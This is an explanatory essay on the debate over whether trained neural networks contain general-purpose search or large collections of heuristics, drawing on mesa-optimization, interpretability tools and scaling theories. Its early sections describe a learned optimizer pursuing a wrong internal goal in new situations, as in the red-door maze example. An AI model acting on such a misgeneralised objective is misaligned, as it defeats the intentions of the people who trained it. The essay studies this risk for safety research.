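# Do trained neural networks learn general-purpose search or large collections of heuristics?

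## What the dispute is about and the concepts it uses

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, starts with random weights and changes them in small steps so that the network's outputs score better on some measure, such as winning games or predicting the next word of a text. The trained network may play strong chess or write working software, but training does not produce a description of the method the network uses. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have argued over what kind of method it is likely to be.

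Views on this question range between two extremes. One is that a capable network contains general-purpose search, a single procedure that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for reaching it. The other is that the network contains a very large number of heuristics, narrow rules that each map features of a situation to an action or judgment and work only in some situations. If no single algorithm unifies the outputs of these rules, the network is a bag of heuristics, and any apparent planning comes from their combined outputs.

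*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the question its present form. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A trained network that fits this definition is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"), and the training procedure that produced it is the base optimizer. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer, because the definition depends on the algorithm it runs. For example, a bottle cap designed by a person to keep water in a bottle is the product of that person's optimization, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm.

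The paper uses a maze example to explain why a network's internal workings matter as well as its behavior. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce identical behavior during training. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent with the wrong goal and a good planner would travel efficiently to the wrong place. Hubinger added in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that training behavior also can't distinguish a network with an internal objective from a network of heuristics that produces the same outputs, though the two may act very differently in new situations. Critics answered that the simple rule "walk toward red" would also go wrong when the colors change, without any search. That is a fair objection to treating search as the only source of the danger, but it leaves open which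 kind of network training tends to produce.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues leaned toward search for hard, varied tasks. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of their paper that they also posted online, they suggested that a network trained to play chess well without outside help would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Commenters, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied that a capable network might have no such structure, because a very large set of learned heuristics could play chess well given enough capacity and training. They added that search uses far more computation than heuristics, so training under a tight limit on computation should favor heuristics.

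The two sides disagreed less about existing systems than this exchange suggests. Hubinger said on AXRP that most networks of the time probably had no internal search, and he guessed that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was a "grab bag of heuristics". In a different discussion, Shah used a looser definition of optimization and argued that deep learning could reach human-level generality only by producing a new optimizing system. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on definitions, and a small example helps distinguish them.

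### Three programs that cross a grid

In this example, a program must get from S (column 1, row 1) to G (column 5, row 5) on a grid of five columns and five rows. It moves one square at a time and cannot move diagonally. Two squares in column 3 are walls (#).

```
row 5    .  .  .  .  G
row 4    .  .  .  .  .
row 3    .  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  .  #  .  .
row 1    S  .  #  .  .
column   1  2  3  4  5
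```

One program is a table of stored moves for a single route: on square (1,1) go right, on (2,1) go up, and so on. Another uses two rules of thumb: step right if the square to the right is free, and otherwise step up. The last program runs A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored. For each square, it adds the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, here the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It explores the square with the lowest total, adds that square's free neighbors to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Because the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* returns a shortest route.

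On the original grid, all these programs reach the goal in eight moves, and if A* breaks ties by moving right, they take the same route. They behave differently when something changes.

| Change to the grid | Stored moves | Rules of thumb | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goal in 8 moves | Goal in 8 moves | Goal in 8 moves |
| Wall added at (4,3) | Stops against the new wall | Goes around it; goal in 8 moves | Goal in 8 moves |
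| Walls added at (4,3) and (3,4) | Stops against the new wall | Enters a dead end at (3,3) and stops | Goal in 8 moves, along the top row |
| Original walls, goal moved to (1,5) | Walks to the old goal | Walks to the old goal | Goal in 4 moves |

A* also explores the dead end at (3,3), with four steps taken and an estimated four remaining, for a total of eight. It finds no new free neighbor there, so it returns to its list of unexplored squares and continues from (2,4), which has the same total. The rules of thumb keep no list, so they have no saved alternative to return to.

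Moving the goal tests whether a program is retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal when only the goal input changes. A* is retargetable, but the stored moves and the two rules are not, because they have the old goal built into them. A program can be retargetable without using search. For example, a slightly better rule of thumb could take the goal as an input and step toward the goal's column if that square is free, and otherwise toward its row. This rule goes straight to (1,5) but still stops in the dead end. For a network, reaching a moved goal is therefore weaker evidence of search than reaching a moved goal behind an unfamiliar obstacle.

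One could also add rules, such as "If both squares ahead are walls, go back and take the other exit." This rule gets the program out of this dead end, and further rules would deal with other traps. For any fixed set of grids, a long enough list of rules gives the right moves on all of them. The dispute is over whether training produces enormous lists of this kind in networks, and how far they generalize beyond the situations in training. Only the simplest case is settled. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a model that learns a separate output for every input, like the stored moves, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

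### Tree search and the networks that play games

A* saves work by exploring promising squares first. Brute-force tree search instead lists every sequence of moves up to some depth, then picks the first move of the best sequence. Even on a simple grid, choosing among four directions for eight steps gives 4⁸, or 65,536, sequences. In chess, with about thirty legal moves per turn, four turns give about 810,000.

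Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the late 2010s, examines some lines of play more than others. It builds a tree of positions over many rounds. In each round it follows a path from the current position, favoring moves that have scored well or have rarely been tried. At the end of the path it adds a new position, estimates its value (by random play to the end of the game or with an evaluation function) and updates the average score of every position along the path. When time runs out, it usually plays the move it has visited most often.

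Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine this method with trained networks. A policy network scores the possible moves, and a value network estimates how good a position is; a single network can do both jobs. The policy directs the tree search toward high-scoring moves, and the value estimate replaces random play. Programmers wrote the tree search as ordinary code outside the network, so nobody doubts that AlphaZero as a whole searches, but it is an open question whether the network itself does.

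That network answers in one forward pass, a single run from input to output with a fixed amount of computation. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, applies this limit to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Within one pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so the number of layers caps the number of steps that can follow one another. Layers also don't usually share weights, so if the network needs a subroutine at five depths, training has to build it five times. Another essay, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, concludes from the same limits that a network with room for only a few steps of Monte Carlo tree search would probably do better with heuristics. The argument counts against textbook search algorithms inside a single pass, but much less against search by a language model that writes out a chain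 of thought, because each new word takes another pass and the model can build on what it has already written.

Comparisons between game programs use the Elo rating, a scale on which differences predict results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of about 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points about 91 percent. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites a rating of 3055 for AlphaGo Zero's network without its tree search. That rating can be compared with those of other Go players on the same scale, but not with a chess player's.

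### What people mean by "search"

In its narrowest sense, search means enumerating candidates and evaluating them, as A* does with squares and Monte Carlo tree search does with moves. The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues uses this meaning and also requires the objective to be explicit. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

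Other writers use "search" even when a system looks ahead along only one sequence of steps. For example, a program moving through a grid might predict which square its rules will take it to in three steps, then use that prediction to choose its next step. The program does more than react to its current square, but much less than A*, because it doesn't compare alternatives.

The broadest use of "search" covers any procedure that leads from a goal to a plan, provided it handles a wide class of goals. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who expects trained networks to develop general-purpose search, uses the word this way. One critic objected that this definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations that computes the answer directly without trying candidates. The two agreed that human problem-solvers evaluate few complete solutions and spend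 most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, but they disagreed about whether to call this search. Wentworth considered it efficient search, while the critic called it "not very search-like".

Much of the wider disagreement comes from mixing these meanings in the same way. Slides for a fall 2024 lecture at MIT, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, list four examples of search: best-of-N sampling (produce several answers and keep the best), beam search (extend a few promising partial answers at once), Monte Carlo tree search and chain of thought. The first three compare candidates by design, but a chain of thought may follow a single line. Someone who finds a future move represented inside a chess network can truthfully report look-ahead, but a reader who has A* in mind will think the result is stronger than it is. Similarly, showing that a network does not enumerate moves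 is evidence against search in the narrow sense, but almost no evidence against search in Wentworth's sense.

### Tools for looking inside a network

A network's outputs on familiar inputs cannot show whether it learned general-purpose search or a large collection of heuristics, so much of the evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the network's internal activity. Three tools are common in this research.

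A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. For a network that crosses grids, a probe might predict from the middle layers which square the network will occupy three moves later. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form it can extract, but the network may not use that information. *Searching for Search* gives the example of probes that read "king safety" from AlphaZero's activity but may have picked up something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from raw facts about the position, so careful studies run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

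Activation patching tests whether a component of a network causally affects its output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, such as the original grid and the grid with a wall at (4,3), and copy one component's activity from the second run into the first. If the network now steps up at (3,3) instead of right, that component carries information about the wall, and the choice of move depends on it. The method measures the component's effect for one pair of inputs but does not identify the computation, because a network would change its move under the patch whether it used a rule of thumb that checks the next square or a search that rejects the blocked route.

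Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers switch off a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure what gets worse. A large drop in performance shows that something depended on the component. But switching it off may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, which would make the damage weak evidence of what the component normally does. If performance doesn't drop, that may only mean that other parts can do the same work.

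A failure to find search is harder to interpret than a success. *Searching for Search* observes that a researcher who wants to learn whether a network proposes candidates may end up testing whether it proposes them in a format that a simple probe can read. The candidates also may not be moves. Human players often search over threats, asking what a good plan would have to prevent, and a probe for candidate moves would find nothing in a network that did the same. Evidence for search in the narrow sense would therefore have to show that the network's activity contains at least two alternative continuations and some evaluation of each, and that changing an evaluation changes the choice.

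## Arguments over whether solving new problems requires internal search

Much of the expectation that capable networks will contain search comes from an argument about what unfamiliar problems demand, which needs no look inside a network. The fullest version is by John Wentworth, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He starts from the work history of one person, who over a couple of years built a prototype of an office, dealt with neighbors' complaints about a party, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. This person did most of his tasks only once, and did them reasonably well. Wentworth takes this as a sign that people have a general ability to find plans, and he gives reasons to expect the same ability in trained networks. Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, added a point in a comment that Wentworth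 accepted as missing from the essay. With that point included as premise 2, the argument is:

1. People can find workable plans for almost any ordinary goal, including goals they have never had before, and a network with the same breadth must be able to do so too.
2. Some problems will differ so much from the network's training that it cannot have memorized the answers, or even nearly correct ones.
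3. Hard problems break down into smaller problems, so a procedure that accepts any goal can also work on its own subproblems.
4. Such a procedure can be efficient, because it can generate new heuristics when it needs them and because the same heuristics serve many goals in one environment.
5. Training favors compact solutions, and one reusable procedure is more compact than a separate method for each kind of problem.
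6. Training on sufficiently varied problems will therefore tend to produce general-purpose search, if the network's architecture can express it.

Wentworth illustrates premise 3 with a program that looks for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. In the process, it finds routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento. These routes have different endpoints, so a procedure with Seattle built into it could not find them. He therefore expects training to produce a retargetable procedure, not just a planner for one fixed goal.

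### Where new heuristics could come from

Premise 4 addresses the objection that a general searcher would seem to need new heuristics for every new task, since efficient search needs heuristics and heuristics are specialized. Wentworth's main answer is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide to the full one. The A* program that crossed the grid used this kind of heuristic when it estimated the remaining steps as the exact number needed if the walls were removed. If the grid also had locked doors, ignoring the locks would give another usable estimate, and a program could derive it without any experience of locked doors.

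His example is someone planning a grocery trip with a full calendar and a dozen stores to choose from. The shopper first considers only time and looks for a free slot. Then they pick a store near wherever they will be, remember that frozen food has to go straight home, and move the trip to the end of the day. They never list complete trips and compare them. Most of the work is finding the tightest constraint and dealing with it first.

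Wentworth adds that heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. "Find a free slot first" helps a busy person plan meetings, vacations and workouts, though it would be less useful to someone with plenty of time. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for most road trips, whatever their endpoints. He argues that this is because an environment imposes the same few constraints on many different goals, so heuristics that come from relaxing those constraints remain useful when the goal changes.

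This part of the premise can also support the other side. If heuristics carry over between goals, a network could pursue many goals with a fixed stock of heuristics and a goal input, as the improved rule of thumb did by stepping toward whichever square was the goal. Relaxation is harder to explain this way because it produces heuristics the network did not have before. But relaxation also depends on knowledge. Leon Lang, a commenter on Wentworth's essay, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since a solver must already understand the problem well enough to know which constraints to drop. The grocery shopper, for example, knows from experience that he is short of time and has plenty of stores to choose from.

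### Vendrov's argument from a fixed budget

Earlier in August 2022, Ivan Vendrov argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He used "search" narrowly, to mean evaluating candidates and returning the best. He disputed Hubinger and colleagues' description-length argument that training favors search because instructions for finding a policy can be much shorter than the policy itself.

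Vendrov thought this described human programmers better than gradient descent. Programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Taken to an extreme, that preference leads to bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order and is about as short as a sorting program can be, but uselessly slow. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed. As an illustration, Vendrov gave a budget of at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Evaluating each candidate uses part of this budget that could have gone into a better direct policy, and training does little or nothing to favor networks with short descriptions. Vendrov suggested that the outcome might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

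He allowed for exceptions. An agent trained in randomized mazes may learn to search, because such mazes have few regularities for a direct policy to exploit, which makes search relatively efficient. Evolution may also have favored search more than gradient descent does, since a genome has to specify a brain in compressed form, while today's networks have no such bottleneck. His argument also does not rule out goal-directed behavior without search. A thermostat, for example, compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering candidate actions.

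In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov wrote that it had moved him substantially toward expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation this would require. He called general methods for generating heuristics, such as relaxation, "a strong argument" for that view. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly, and not for transformers.

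He still rejected the claim that training favors compact programs. He argued that training keeps the weights small, which is different from keeping the program short. He added that if large models were compact, researchers should be able to shrink one like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance dropped sharply after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that pressure toward small weights might be roughly equivalent to pressure toward short programs, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter a great deal if it were true. Neither settled the point, so premise 5 is weaker than premise 4.

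Even if search would improve performance, gradient descent might not find it. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Training makes small changes that mostly have to improve the score, and much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before any of it helps. In the grid example, a list of unexplored squares is useless without a rule for choosing among them. A good heuristic, however, can raise the score as soon as it appears.

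Vendrov's fixed budget, like the limit on serial steps, applies mainly to a single forward pass and much less to a model that writes out a chain of thought. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to save and recall information would favor internal optimization by giving a learned algorithm more time to finish its computations.

### New problems can have familiar parts

Premise 2 is the most direct reason to think that heuristics must fail somewhere. Ruthenis's comment describes agents that face circumstances they have never encountered, where a fatal mistake leaves no chance to learn by trial and error. Such conditions would directly pressure the agents to become general. Ruthenis sees a milder version of this in machine learning, where models mostly do not see the same training example twice.

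But a network that has not memorized an answer may still have learned all the parts it needs to construct one. Ruthenis's essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes how this might work. When a prompt sets a made-up variable, "vulpnftj", to −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, language models answer 2, although the word almost certainly never served as a variable in their training data. Ruthenis imagines that a model has learned an arithmetic module with empty slots for names and values. The model would recognize the type of problem and fill in the slots. More abstract modules, for solving equations or for general mathematical reasoning, would select and configure the simpler ones in the same way.

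Ruthenis thinks language models do everything this way. The essay argues that they have an enormous stock of modules but can't make new ones after training, and so lack general intelligence, which it describes as a "heuristics generator" that can pursue any objective. The argument then depends on how much a model can do by recombining the modules it has. That could be a lot, since a network with 1,000 separate skills could choose four of them in about 41 billion ways. Language models have since solved open mathematical problems, so either recombination can do more than Ruthenis supposed or the models do search, perhaps only in the text they write.

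A simple model by Hubinger and colleagues makes it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of possible policies in half. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning heuristics, or it can spend f(x) of them on building an internal optimizer that contributes x bits in whatever situation the network meets. Each situation then receives a total of

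(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, suppose P is 1,000, each bit of internal optimization takes 20 bits to build, and the network has room for at most 20 bits of it. With 10 kinds of situation, heuristics alone provide 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each kind, while building the largest possible optimizer uses 400 bits and provides 600/10 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds, heuristics alone provide only 10 bits for each, and the optimizer raises the total to 26. The two approaches break even at 20 kinds of situation, and search provides more bits when there are more than 20.

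The model supports the argument for search only if every situation needs its own policy. If the 100 situations fall into 10 groups and the same heuristics work throughout each group, N is effectively 10 and heuristics again do better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague and that the model makes questionable simplifications. Because the model assumes there is no recombination, which is what defenders of the heuristics picture rely on, it is not evidence against their view. It does show that the variety of training problems matters less than how much their solutions have in common.

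Those who think recombination is not enough usually point to humans. One participant in the discussion of Vendrov's post called search central to human abilities. Vendrov answered that humans succeed mainly because of culture, since language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge across generations. The participant replied that culture and search both matter. A bundle of heuristics could not build a steam engine without a long process of trial and error, whereas people did not need generations of breeding to produce better engineers. Culture explains why an engineer starts with so many useful parts, but someone still has to combine them in a way nobody has tried. Psychologists have had a similar argument about the mind. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* grants that specialized mechanisms are the best way to handle problems with a small range of possible solutions, such as navigating physical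 space, but finds it difficult to see how such mechanisms alone would let people solve novel problems.

By 2025 Wentworth was also defending general intelligence on grounds of efficiency. He argued that the world has too many dimensions for people to have learned what they know by something close to brute-force trial and error. *Science in a High-Dimensional World* illustrates the difficulty with early scientists trying to find out what determines a sled's speed. The candidates include the slope, the weight, the material, the weather and even a curse on the sled. According to a rough calculation in the discussion of *everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization*, if n things can vary and only one matters, a step in a random direction makes about 1/√n as much progress as a step in the right direction, or 1 percent as much with 10,000 dimensions.

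The efficiency argument is a good one against blind trial and error, but gradient descent isn't blind. It calculates how to change all the weights at once to improve the score, so it could build up a very large collection of heuristics without the inefficiency of random steps. The argument has more force after training, when a network is given a new problem and has no gradient to follow. Even then, heuristics that respond to features of the problem would do much better than random guesses. The argument therefore shows that a general problem-solver needs some guidance about where to look, which either search or heuristics could provide.

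### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced part of this informal debate with a proof. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the chances of each outcome stay the same over time. The agent receives goals made up of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", and some goals offer a choice between two or more sequences. It counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof shows that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out a model of its environment from them. If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, the error in the recovered estimate of p is at most

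√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when the agent can handle 11 subgoals and about 0.024 when it can handle 1,001.

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose that stepping right from a certain square succeeds 70 percent of the time. The agent can satisfy its goal either by moving up first and then succeeding at most k times in 100 attempts at stepping right, or by moving left first and then succeeding more than k times. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect agent moves left when k is small and switches to moving up once k reaches 70, and dividing 70 by 100 gives the probability. A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

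Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the conditions of the proof, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, an agent can choose the best action for every goal that concerns only the next state without revealing anything about the probabilities, so a world model is necessary only for goals with several steps.

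Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. His version for random choices requires δ to be below one half. He also showed that a model can be recovered from a less general agent, one that can handle goals offering a choice between just two sequences.

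These results count against one version of the heuristics view, in which a network can become broadly competent at long tasks using rules that carry no information about the consequences of actions. They do not show that a general agent searches. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they note that people also generalize with fast heuristics. The theorem concerns only which action the agent takes for each situation and goal, so it would hold for A*, a collection of heuristics or an impossibly large table of stored moves if they all chose the same actions.

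### Whether the conclusion uses "search" in the same sense

In the discussion of Vendrov's post, a critic objected that Wentworth's broad definition of search seemed to cover lookup tables and "literally every way to solve problems". Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a few problems. He added that AI researchers have historically used "search" in this sense, and that the case for mesa-optimization depends on it.

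Others had similar doubts about the essay itself. Oliver Sourbut preferred to keep "search" for processes that weigh proposals, and would call a direct calculation, such as inverting a matrix, a heuristic. Alex Turner suggested the name "general-purpose planning" because "search" makes people think of algorithms like A*. Wentworth wanted people to think of A* because, like the search he had in mind, it works on partial routes and does not compare complete plans.

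Wentworth's reply to the lookup-table objection deals with small tables but not with large collections of heuristics. A network with a million heuristics that together turn almost any ordinary goal into a workable plan would satisfy his definition of general-purpose search, even if no single procedure unified them. In this broad sense, general-purpose search follows from premise 1 almost by definition, without the premises about recursion, relaxation and compactness. The conclusion is then safe, but we learn nothing from it about the network's internal structure.

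Wentworth goes further and argues that there is a relatively high chance trained systems will contain something like a reusable search module that takes in an explicit objective, which researchers might then redirect as a safety measure. He also thinks a system could gain capabilities rapidly once it acquires general-purpose search. Breadth of ability does not establish either claim, because both depend on training favoring one shared procedure over many separate ones. The objections about compactness and reachability matter most here. Vendrov's argument gives a reason to doubt that networks enumerate many candidates in a single pass, but a network could have the module Wentworth describes without doing that.

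Relaxation offers a better way to tell the two pictures apart, because a network that used it could produce heuristics it never learned in training. Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on Wentworth's essay, proposed testing whether an agent can generate new heuristics for a task or only reuses the few it already has. In the grid example, researchers could take a network trained on grids without locked doors, add locked doors, explain the rule for opening them, and check whether its first attempts took the keys into account. Success would be hard to attribute to heuristics about locks, but the test would also have to rule out skills learned from similar problems, such as fetching one object before going to another.

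## Theories of scaling that treat ability as many separately learned skills

The way networks improve as they grow is another reason to expect large collections of heuristics. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. When researchers train models with more parameters (weights) or more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. The curve is usually close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in parameters or text removes about the same fraction of the loss that remains above some floor. Individual abilities can appear more abruptly, absent in one model and present in a somewhat larger one. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps.

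### How small skills add up to a smooth curve

According to this theory, the knowledge needed to predict text comes in discrete units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a habit of punctuation or a procedure for adding numbers, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first. If we rank the quanta from most to least common, the k-th one helps with a share of tokens proportional to

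k^−(a+1),

where a is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token depends on only one quantum, and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it.

A network that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on tokens that need any of the others. Adding up the shares of those tokens gives approximately

∫ₙ^∞ k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a / a,

so the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor, is proportional to n^−a. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the excess loss falls with size at the same rate.

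For data, the theory assumes that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A training set of size D contains about D·k^−(a+1) examples of the k-th quantum, leaving out a constant. The last quantum to reach τ examples therefore has a rank n proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). Putting this into n^−a gives an excess loss proportional to

D^−(a/(a+1)).

Suppose a is 0.5. The 100th quantum is then 100^1.5, or 1,000, times rarer than the first, so learning it takes 1,000 times as much data. Ten times the data lets the network learn about 4.6 times as many quanta, which cuts the excess loss to about 46 percent of its previous value.

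Real language models improve more slowly. For Pythia, a family of openly available models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the number of parameters. At that rate, a network ten times larger still has 83 percent of the excess loss, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. If the theory is right, most of a large model's skills are rarely needed.

### Tests on parity puzzles and on text

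The same paper tests the theory on an artificial dataset of parity puzzles. In each puzzle, a network receives 100 bits and must output whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. The 500 puzzles used different sets of positions, and extra bits indicated which puzzle to solve. Puzzle frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4, so some puzzles were much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, after a long period without visible progress, and roughly in order of frequency, but their average loss fell smoothly.

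The exponents matched less well. The predicted exponent for the fall in loss with training steps was 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45, because the rare puzzles took less extra time to learn than expected. Loss also fell faster with data than predicted when a was small, possibly because the researchers stopped training before the networks had learned every puzzle. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests why the puzzles behave as if independent even though they share a network. Training changes the weights useful for common puzzles much faster than those useful for rare ones, so the network in effect learns the puzzles in separate stages.

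This experiment shows that many sudden gains can add up to a power law. But the researchers built separate skills and their frequencies into the data, so it can't show that learning from text works the same way.

For text, Michaud and colleagues compared how well Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters predicted individual tokens. A few predictions improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. The theory can explain this if several quanta contribute to one prediction. This also makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

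They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on each token. They then grouped tokens with similar results, assuming that the model used the same internal mechanism to predict them. Many groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. Another, from a model trained on children's stories, consisted of commas after phrases about time.

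If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the theory's power law, with a slope of about −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of size against rank. The researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory depends on how far the slope is from −1. That distance, a, should be 0.083 but came out as 0.24. A network ten times larger would keep 83 percent of the excess loss if a were 0.083, but only 58 percent if a were 0.24. On the parity networks, where the correct slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The method is therefore too inaccurate to test the prediction, although it did find recognizable skills.

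### Other explanations of the same curves

Several other theories produce power laws without requiring a network to learn skills one at a time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) includes the quantization model as a special case, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies how a network's loss depends on its width, which is the number of values it uses to represent a token at each layer. Language models need to represent many more features of text than that, so their representations of features overlap, which is called superposition. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of overlap in a small artificial model. With little overlap, the model represented only the most common features, so its loss depended on the features it had not learned, much as in the quantization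 model. With a lot of overlap, it represented every feature imperfectly, and its loss fell in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies, because representations interfere less when they are spread over more dimensions.

Four families of open language models fit the second pattern, which counts against the idea that larger models improve mainly by adding skills they completely lacked. However, the artificial model has no transformer layers, so it is a better explanation of how well a network can store features than of what the network does with them. Liu's later overview, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, adds that layers reduce error mainly by averaging. If so, the typical prediction gains little from the longer chain of steps that a search would need, though a few predictions could still depend on one.

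The most impressive rival predicts the exponent for data directly from the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurements. The strength of the statistical connection between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, as n^−β. The uncertainty about the next token also falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the part above its floor shrinks as n^−γ. In a training set of P tokens, random variation hides any connection weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use tokens only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)), and its excess loss is proportional to

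P^−(γ/(2β)).

If γ were 0.3 and β were 1, for example, ten times the data would let the model use tokens about three times as far back and would reduce the excess loss to 71 percent of its earlier value. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the results when Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. It assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of the text within its reach, but the formula would be the same whether the network did this with discrete skills or in some other way.

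The loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections, designed so that no power law governed how often each point or connection came up. Under the quantization model, skills that are about equally common should all be learned at about the same time. Yet the loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data. The task only requires learning a table of probabilities, so a smooth curve of this kind can appear even when a task involves no search.

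*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to derive a formula for models that read a limited amount of text several times. In this formula, both the number of parameters and the amount of distinct text limit how many quanta a model can learn. Other researchers explain scaling by regularities in language itself. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from word frequencies, but does not predict its exact exponent. Because a smooth loss curve has so many possible explanations, it is at best weak evidence for a large collection of heuristics.

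### Search as one skill among many

Even if the quantization model is correct, a network could still contain search. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly enough to include a module that "implements an algorithm", and that algorithm could be A*. If a search procedure lowered the loss by 2 bits on one token in 10,000, learning it would reduce the average loss by only 0.0002 bits per token. That drop would be too small to notice on a loss curve, even if the procedure made the network much better at planning.

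The theory also suggests that a network might learn search fairly early if it learned skills purely in order of how often they are useful, because a procedure that works for many goals should be useful more often than a rule for one of them. But the 2023 model treats quanta as independent, so it does not account for the possibility that a network may have to learn the parts of search before it can benefit from the whole.

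Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on a new set of parity puzzles in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Four simple puzzles each used a different 4 of 64 bits, and a harder puzzle used all 16 of those bits. When training included all five puzzles equally often, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard puzzle alone learned it in that time. Frequency cannot explain why the networks learned the simple puzzles first, since all five were equally common. A plausible explanation is that the networks solved the simple puzzles in an early layer and combined the four answers in a later one. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the hard puzzle faster than networks with one.

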